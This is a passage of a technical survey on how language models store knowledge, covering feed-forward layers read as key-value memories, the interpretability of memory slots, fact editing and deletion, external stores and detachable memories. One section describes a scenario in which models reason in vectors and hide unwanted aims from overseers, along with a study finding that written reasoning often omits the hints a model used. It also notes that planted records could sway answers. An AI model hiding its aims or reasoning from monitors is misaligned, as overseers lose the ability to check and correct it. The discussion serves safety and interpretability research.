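output = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the vector for the text so far, and the keys kᵢ and values vᵢ come from the layer's two weight matrices. This is an attention read without the softmax. The number max(0, x · kᵢ), which they call the memory coefficient, shows how strongly the text activates entry i. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so a way to read them would cover most of the model.

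Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 entries in each layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television series.

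The values were harder to read. Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next words, using the matrix that the model applies to its final vector. They then checked whether the top word was the one that followed the key's strongest example. It almost never was in the lower ten layers. The match rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Some values were very clear. One value in layer 15 had "part" as its top word, and 92% of its key's 50 strongest examples continued with that word, as in "owing in large part".

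Single entries also reveal little about a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's entries. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single entry. The exceptions often involved common words such as "the" or very short inputs.

These results support the comparison with a memory, but they only partly reveal its contents. Three examples out of 25 is a low threshold for a pattern, and only one student labelled each key. The 25 strongest examples may also differ from the many weaker activations that contribute to the layer's output. The examples for one key mostly ended in "press", which sometimes meant journalists and sometimes pushing a button.

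### Later tests of that reading

Many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature will have one clear meaning. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on five language models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. The table shows one of their tests, in which a probe predicts properties of a text, such as sentiment, from the features the text activates.

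| Probe accuracy | Sparse autoencoder | Feed-forward entries | Untrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.837 |

The feed-forward entries did almost as well as the autoencoder, which favours Geva and colleagues' approach. But a transformer with random weights did only somewhat worse. Random layers still pass on information about which words are in the text, and a trained probe can use that information to score well. A high probe score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for an untrained network.

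Ye and colleagues also measured how much of a layer's output remained when they kept only its ten most active entries. These explained 16% of the variation in Gemma's output and 24% in Llama's, so most of the output came from the combined effect of many other entries. They also examined a separate network trained to imitate an entire feed-forward layer, and found that most of its features had no close counterpart in the layer itself. Researchers who use such a network to interpret a model may therefore be studying the network's features rather than the model's.

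Researchers still use the key-value interpretation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses it to study arithmetic in symbols, text and code, but does not test the interpretation itself. *MemoryLLM* (2026), unrelated to the 2024 system of the same name, treats feed-forward layers as a memory that can be looked up for each token. In its 1-billion-parameter model, similar keys cluster and a few unusually large coefficients contribute most of the output. That would make the layers easier to interpret than the ones Geva and colleagues studied. But the model was designed to be interpretable, so ordinary transformers may not share this pattern.

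### What the slots of newer memories hold

A single row in Engram's table may have no meaning of its own. Different phrases share rows, an effect Lin compares to averaging, and the model has to combine 16 rows to represent a phrase. The table might still seem easier to read than a feed-forward layer because each lookup starts from a known phrase.

Cheng and colleagues looked instead at Engram's gates, which opened at the end of names and set phrases in both Chinese and English. But the main model calculates eight gate values for each token, and Cheng and colleagues say in a footnote that not every branch shows an interpretable pattern. They displayed the values that best fitted the expected pattern. *Lngram* shows similar behaviour for "Alexander the Great", but in only two examples.

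A gate is also an incomplete measure of influence. As Chen and colleagues explain, a retrieved row's effect on the network depends on both the gate and the value it scales. A gate of 0.1 on a large value can therefore change the network more than a gate of 0.5 on a small one. *Think Twice* avoids this problem by also reporting the size of each addition relative to the vector it changed.

The layer-by-layer analysis suggested that the table works like extra depth, but it doesn't show what any row contains either. Its comparison of the two networks' vectors also used only the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the effect may be smaller in other text.

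Two studies from 2026 come closer to reading individual slots. In one of them, *MoME*, the model chooses memory slots according to a word's context. The memory was most active near the beginning and end of the network and much less active in the middle. In the paper's example, from one head in layer 7, two uses of a word in the same sense activate the same slot, while a use in a different sense activates another. This is a useful sign, but one head can't show how common such slots are.

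*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a run-time memory in which researchers can trace each slot back to the tokens written there. In one test, the model had to find the number 964876, stored under the label 8320 in a text of about 4,000 tokens. At every step of the answer, the model read eight slots in each of two layers. Most of the slots held the correct next digits and some held wrong ones, but the model combined them and produced the right number. Someone who inspected only one slot could have misjudged what the model had retrieved.

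### Whether the entry caused the output

The simplest causal test is to switch a memory off. With its memory table switched off, Engram lost most of its factual knowledge but kept most of its reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues caution that the rest of the network was trained with the table present, so removing it creates conditions that did not occur in training. They therefore rely mainly on the tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension, the most and least affected, where the effect is clearest.

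Even a large drop in image quality when a memory is shut off does not prove that its contents matter. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* reports that closing the memory's gate in a trained model raised its FID, a measure of image quality in which lower is better, from 4.89 to 115, which means the images were ruined. But fixing the gate at 0.10 or 0.25 for every lookup worked as well as the learned gate or better, so the model gained nothing from choosing when to open it. The paper also describes a model trained from scratch with a table of random numbers that never changed, and concludes from these tests that the table's contents hardly mattered.

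Changing the contents while leaving the pathway in place is a better test. Chen and colleagues did this, in effect, when they compressed the table in DeepSeek's model and the model began to name the wrong author for *The Pianoplayers*. This suggests that the contents affect factual answers in a large language model. But compression alters every row slightly, so it can't show which row supplied the name.

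### Why blended vectors resist reading

A memory that adds its items together may not preserve enough information for anyone to list them. If a matrix memory that uses plain addition stores the vector (1, 0) under itself and (0, 1) under itself, the result is

S = [1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If it instead stores (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), each under itself, the result is exactly the same matrix. A person who has only S can test any key and see what it returns, but can't find out which pair of items the model wrote.

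Feed-forward layers have a related problem, in that one entry can respond to several unrelated things. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this happens because the function max(0, x · k) matches keys less precisely than the softmax used in attention, so unrelated facts can share a key. They propose that this sharing lets a layer of fixed size store more knowledge but makes recall noisier. Attention benefits from more precise matching because it often has to find one particular token in the text.

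As evidence, Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment at Anthropic that replaced the usual function with a more selective one. Individual units became much easier to interpret, but the model did worse on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. If this holds in general, making a memory easier to read could reduce how much it stores. This is one experiment, however, and they offer the explanation as a hypothesis in what they call a blog-style discussion.

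### Text against vectors

People can read a text memory without decoding it. When an assistant answered that no days had passed between two museum visits, anyone could read its saved notes and see that the dates were missing. Checking a vector memory for the dates would require a probe trained to recognise them.

Readable notes show only part of what determines a model's answer, which also depends on the model's weights, the rest of the prompt, and how the model interprets the notes. People can read the text that goes into the model, but the model converts it into keys and values before using it, so the later steps are as hard to read as they would be without text memory.

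A vector can also hold more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for as much information as nearly 3,900 such tokens. Networks probably use only a small part of this capacity, because small differences between vectors usually have little effect, but the extra room is still a reason for developers to prefer vectors.

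Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) raised a safety concern about this in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. In the scenario, a company gives its models a vector-based memory and lets them pass vectors from one step of reasoning to the next without writing the steps as text, which the scenario calls neuralese. Developers, who had monitored the models by reading their written reasoning, now have to ask a model to summarise its thoughts or try to decode the vectors with limited tools. A model with aims its developers did not want might leave those aims out of its summary.

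One practical reply, which Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged, is that as far as they knew, the leading companies had not adopted the method in their best models. They suggested that the reason was inefficient training, since a model that feeds vectors back into itself can't process all the tokens of a text in parallel. The Neural Turing Machine had the same weakness. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the benefits to eventually outweigh the inefficiency.

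Another reply is that written reasoning is less trustworthy than the contrast implies. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Text is therefore an incomplete source of evidence, but replacing it with vectors would still be a loss, because a person can check text without building a probe or knowing in advance what to look for.

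The concern also doesn't apply equally to every vector memory. Each entry in a key-value cache is a vector, but it belongs to a token that people can read, even if they can't read everything the vector contains. A run-time memory such as Titans blends its entries, but its developers can keep the text it computed them from. The case in *AI 2027* is harder because the model would create new vectors from old ones over many steps, with no text in between to check.

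## Can stored knowledge be corrected, deleted or restricted?

If an assistant's saved notes contain a wrong date, anyone with access to them can correct it. In principle, the owner of any memory that keeps each fact in its own record can change a record, delete it or withhold it from some users without retraining the model. Facts in the model's weights aren't stored in separate records. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can teach it the right date, but this changes weights that the model also uses for other purposes. The model can lose older knowledge and skills as a result, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

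Storing a fact in a separate record gives full control over it only if the model has no other copy, and training often leaves a copy in the weights.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Some methods try to edit a single fact in the weights without general retraining. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats one matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a matrix memory like Kohonen's. Suppose a museum has moved to Leeds. ROME takes the layer's vector at the end of the museum's name as the key k, and uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Leeds". It then changes W so that W k equals v:

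W ← W + (v − W k) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

Here C is the average of k kᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. If C is the identity matrix and k has length 1, this is the delta rule at full strength, and it has the same side effect. For any other key j, the layer's output changes by

(v − W k) × (kᵀ C⁻¹ j) / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

If the fraction is 0.1 for another museum, a tenth of the correction also applies to that museum. Using C minimizes the average disturbance on ordinary text, but it can't leave every other fact unchanged once the keys in use span the whole space.

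MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published later in 2022, makes thousands of edits at once and spreads them over several layers. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested both methods on long series of edits. The edited models lost earlier edits and other abilities slowly at first, then abruptly.

Edits can also change too little. If the museum is now in Leeds, the answer to "Which county is the museum in?" should also change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The weight-editing methods did not consistently change related facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

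### Keeping corrections in an outside store

SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), leaves the original model unchanged and stores each correction as text. A classifier scores how relevant each stored correction is to an incoming question. If one is relevant enough, a second, smaller model answers the question using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers.

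GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2023), stores vectors instead. When the model makes a mistake, GRACE saves the activation at one layer as a key and trains a value that produces the right output. If a later activation falls within the key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output.

In both systems, removing a correction restores the model's old behaviour exactly, and adding one doesn't change any weights. The difficulty is deciding when a correction applies. If GRACE's radius is too small, a reworded question will get the old answer, and if it is too large, the correction will affect unrelated questions. EngramEdit matches exact sequences of tokens, which reduces unwanted matches but causes more misses. The old fact stays in the weights, so it returns whenever the lookup misses.

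An outside store can also make errors last longer. A mistake in one conversation normally disappears when the conversation ends, but a mistake in a saved note can affect every later session until someone corrects it. The assistant that missed a change in its user's yoga schedule would keep giving the old number. A false record that someone plants in the store can likewise keep affecting the answers of a model that relies on it.

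A link from each record to its source makes such errors easier to find. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores facts as text with these links, so a person can trace a wrong answer to an entry. Correcting the entry helps only if the model then retrieves it. In the paper's error analysis on PopQA, most mistakes came from retrieving the wrong entry, and fewer came from failing to look anything up. The model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved correctly.

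### Updating only the slots a fact uses

A memory layer holds its knowledge in a large table of trained slots, so it might allow small changes to the weights with few side effects. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and one memory layer of a million slots. They found that updating every slot the model reads while learning a fact still causes forgetting, because some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore gave each slot a score:

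score(i) = (share of this batch's reads that go to slot i) × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i. Suppose two slots each receive 2% of the reads for a new fact. A slot that the model reads in nine of the general batches scores about 0.09, while one that it reads in all 1,000 scores 0, however often the model reads it for the new fact. At each step, training changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

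Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using a batch of paraphrases for each, then tested it on Natural Questions to measure how much it had forgotten. The F1 score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices. It fell by only 11% with sparse updates, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The model also forgot less with sparse updates when it learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia.

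Part of the gap comes from the training algorithm. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the sparse updates, but trained full fine-tuning and LoRA with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, those two methods forgot less but also learned less. Sparse updates still forgot the least when all three methods used AdamW.

*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer drawback of the method. The researchers added three memory layers to an existing 500-million-parameter model and trained it on four-choice medical exam questions.

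| | Medical exam, % correct | TriviaQA, % correct | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory updates | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

The sparse updates caused almost no forgetting, but the model gained only about half as much on the exam as it did with LoRA. The table shows the result for Gupta and colleagues' own rule for choosing slots. With the scoring rule from Lin and colleagues, the same design gained 0.2 points. A method can avoid forgetting by learning very little, so forgetting should be judged alongside the exam gain. The experiment covered one small model and one subject, and the researchers call it work in progress.

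*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), by contrast, reports that full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged performance on tasks such as GSM8K. It also finds that the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the task.

Even with sparse updates, a fact is typically spread across many slots, so there is no single record to correct. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model read both for a question and for every paraphrase of its answer, and typically found between 100 and 500. They found 169 for the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, although updating 25 slots was enough to teach the answer. Those slots can also hold parts of other facts, so emptying them could damage those facts too. The experiments tested only adding facts, not removing them.

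### Training a model to leave facts in a database

Wu and colleagues, who developed the Memorizing Transformer, point out that sensitive information can easily be cleared from its external memory but not from a model's parameters. Clearing the memory removes all of a document that a user supplied after training, but if the model also trained on that document, its weights may still contain some of it.

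Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. Later papers call their design a limited memory language model (LMLM). It works as follows:

1. A language model marks specific facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copies each into a database as an entity, a relation and a value.
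2. The program inserts a database lookup into the text just before each marked fact.
3. During training, the model learns to write the lookup and continue the text after it. The loss leaves out the returned value, so training doesn't reward the model for memorising it.
4. In use, the model writes a lookup when it needs a fact, the program finds the closest match in the database, and the model continues from the result.

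The database had 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They removed the database entries for ten authors (5% of the data) and compared the resulting model with one that had never trained on those authors. The two models' answers showed no statistically significant difference, which is TOFU's standard for successful forgetting. Removing the entries did not harm the model's other abilities, whereas NPO, a method that trains a model to avoid the unwanted answers, reduced general performance.

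Feldman and colleagues repeated the deletion test with Co-LMLM, a later version of the design, and it also passed. Co-LMLM produces a special marker instead of writing its lookup as text, and the program uses the model's hidden vector at that point to search for a matching piece of text. This lets it store facts that don't fit the pattern of entity, relation and value.

TOFU is a favourable test for deletion because it uses invented authors, whom the model can't have read about anywhere else. Real people and events appear in many documents and many wordings. If the system that marks facts misses one of those mentions, ordinary training can put the fact in the weights. Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that nothing remains.

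### What the weights still contain

Both teams measured what their models could still do with the store switched off. T-REx tests how well a model completes short factual statements. The biography score is the share of a model's claims about people that a reference source supports.

| Score, % | Ordinary model of the same size | With the store | Store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
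| LMLM, biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Co-LMLM, T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Co-LMLM, TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| Co-LMLM, biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

*LMLM has 382 million parameters and Co-LMLM has 360 million.*

Feldman and colleagues conclude that knowledge has moved from the weights to the store, based on the large drops between the last two columns. But those drops show how much the models rely on the store. Comparing the first and last columns shows how much less knowledge the weights contain. On TriviaQA the difference is only 1.5 points, because a model this small memorises few of the answers anyway.

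On T-REx, a more informative test, the original LMLM without its store keeps about 74% of the ordinary model's score, and Co-LMLM keeps about 59%. Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses. For example, the model has to supply the last word of a statement that Jaideep Sahni, born in 1968, is an Indian actor, and it could guess "actor" without knowing anything about him. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

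It isn't clear how these results would change with the size of the model or training set. Larger models memorise more, so they might learn more of the facts the marking system misses. A larger training set would also contain more copies of each fact.

Deletion is also harder when the store holds several copies of a fact. Co-LMLM's Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries, one for each marked piece of text, so a person's birthplace may have an entry for every article that mentions it. If someone deletes only the best match, the next lookup may return another copy. Other records can also reveal a deleted fact. If the store no longer has a woman's year of birth but still records that she was 30 in 2010, the model can infer that she was born in 1979 or 1980.

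### Removable collections of restricted text

A company may want a model to use some records only for certain people, or only where the law allows. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) designed SILO to handle legal restrictions. They trained its weights only on public-domain or permissively licensed text, and put text with a higher legal risk, such as copyrighted books, in a datastore that the model could search when in use. If a copyright owner objects, the operator can remove the work from the datastore without retraining. Zhao and colleagues cite SILO as evidence that a model can be trained without certain sources and still reach a competitive perplexity by retrieving them.

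This separation is stricter than the one in an LMLM, because SILO's weights aren't trained on the restricted documents at all. It still depends on sorting the training text correctly, because a permissively licensed page that quotes a restricted book can put the quotation into the weights.

A model can reveal private records in its datastore to its users. In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues found that kNN-LM was more likely to leak private information from its datastore than an ordinary language model was to leak it from its weights. This happens because kNN-LM mixes the lookup's prediction with the network's. Suppose the lookup gives the next digit of a stored phone number a probability of 1 and counts for 25% of the final prediction, while the network gives all ten digits an equal probability. The stored digit then has a probability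 of 0.325 and each of the others 0.075, so a system that picks the most likely token will repeat the number.

Checking the user's permissions before the search keeps forbidden records from reaching the model. This is safer than telling the model to keep a retrieved record secret, because the model might not follow that instruction.

Deleting a record from a datastore also doesn't change any network already trained on that datastore. The Memory Decoder of Wei and colleagues, which is trained to imitate a datastore's lookups, may still reproduce a deleted record. An operator can detach the whole decoder but can't remove a single document from it.

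### Specialised training in a detachable memory

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, used a second network of this kind to protect a model from the side effects of specialised training. They trained a memory with 8 billion parameters on biology tasks and left the main model's weights unchanged. The system blends the two networks' predictions, as Memory Decoder does, but a small network called a router sets the memory's share for each token. A penalty during the router's training pushes this share up on biology examples and down on general ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters.

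| | Biology tasks | Average of five general tests | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.6 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.2 | 51.8 | 18.9 |
| LoRA | 32.1 | 73.6 | 44.0 |
| MemSFT | 42.9 | 83.6 | 85.4 |

*The last column is one of the five general tests.*

Many of the biology tasks use DNA, RNA and protein sequences, which look very different from ordinary text. This probably made the damage from fine-tuning unusually severe. Full fine-tuning on legal tasks, which use ordinary language, lowered the general average from 83.2 to 73.0, while with MemSFT it was 83.8.

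Leaving the main model's weights unchanged did not by itself protect its abilities. When Wang and colleagues fixed the memory's share at 0.7 for every token, the biology score was 29.7 and the general average fell to 44.3. At a share of 0.1, the general average stayed at 83.2, but the biology score was no better than the original model's. The good results therefore depend on the router using the memory at the right times.

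If an operator detaches the memory and the router, the original model is unchanged. The method requires a second large network to run on every token, but the same memory works with main models of different sizes. Wang and colleagues estimate that adapting four models this way took 22% of the computation needed to fine-tune each one fully.

### Facts, skills and aims

Deleting records can remove a fact that a task depends on, but it leaves most of the model's general ability to reason. DeepSeek's model could still do arithmetic without its lookup table. LMLMs do about as well as ordinary models on tests of language understanding, although training discourages them from memorising specific facts.

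MemSFT shows that some specialised skills can be stored in a separate network, but these skills are harder to break into separate records. Wang and colleagues also used a keyword search to put up to 50 of the biology training examples in Qwen3-14B's prompt. This raised the score only to 12.2, compared with 42.9 for the trained memory. A better search might narrow the gap, but the result suggests that the skill involves more than looking up similar cases. Lin and colleagues also doubt that retrieval is enough for reasoning and coding, though they tested their own method only on facts.

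There is much less evidence about what a model tries to achieve and which requests it refuses. Wang and colleagues say MemSFT reduces the "alignment tax", by which they mean the general ability a model loses in specialised training. Their five general tests cover mathematics, Chinese exams, following instructions, academic knowledge and regional knowledge in many languages, but none measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

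The system's behaviour can change even when the main model doesn't, because the memory also helps choose the output. In one geoscience answer, the router gave the memory an average share of 99% for the numbers in the result, so the main model had almost no influence on them. If the router gave the memory a similar share on a request that the main model would refuse, the combined system could answer it. Detaching the memory would prevent this, but correcting individual facts in a datastore would not change what either network had learned to refuse.
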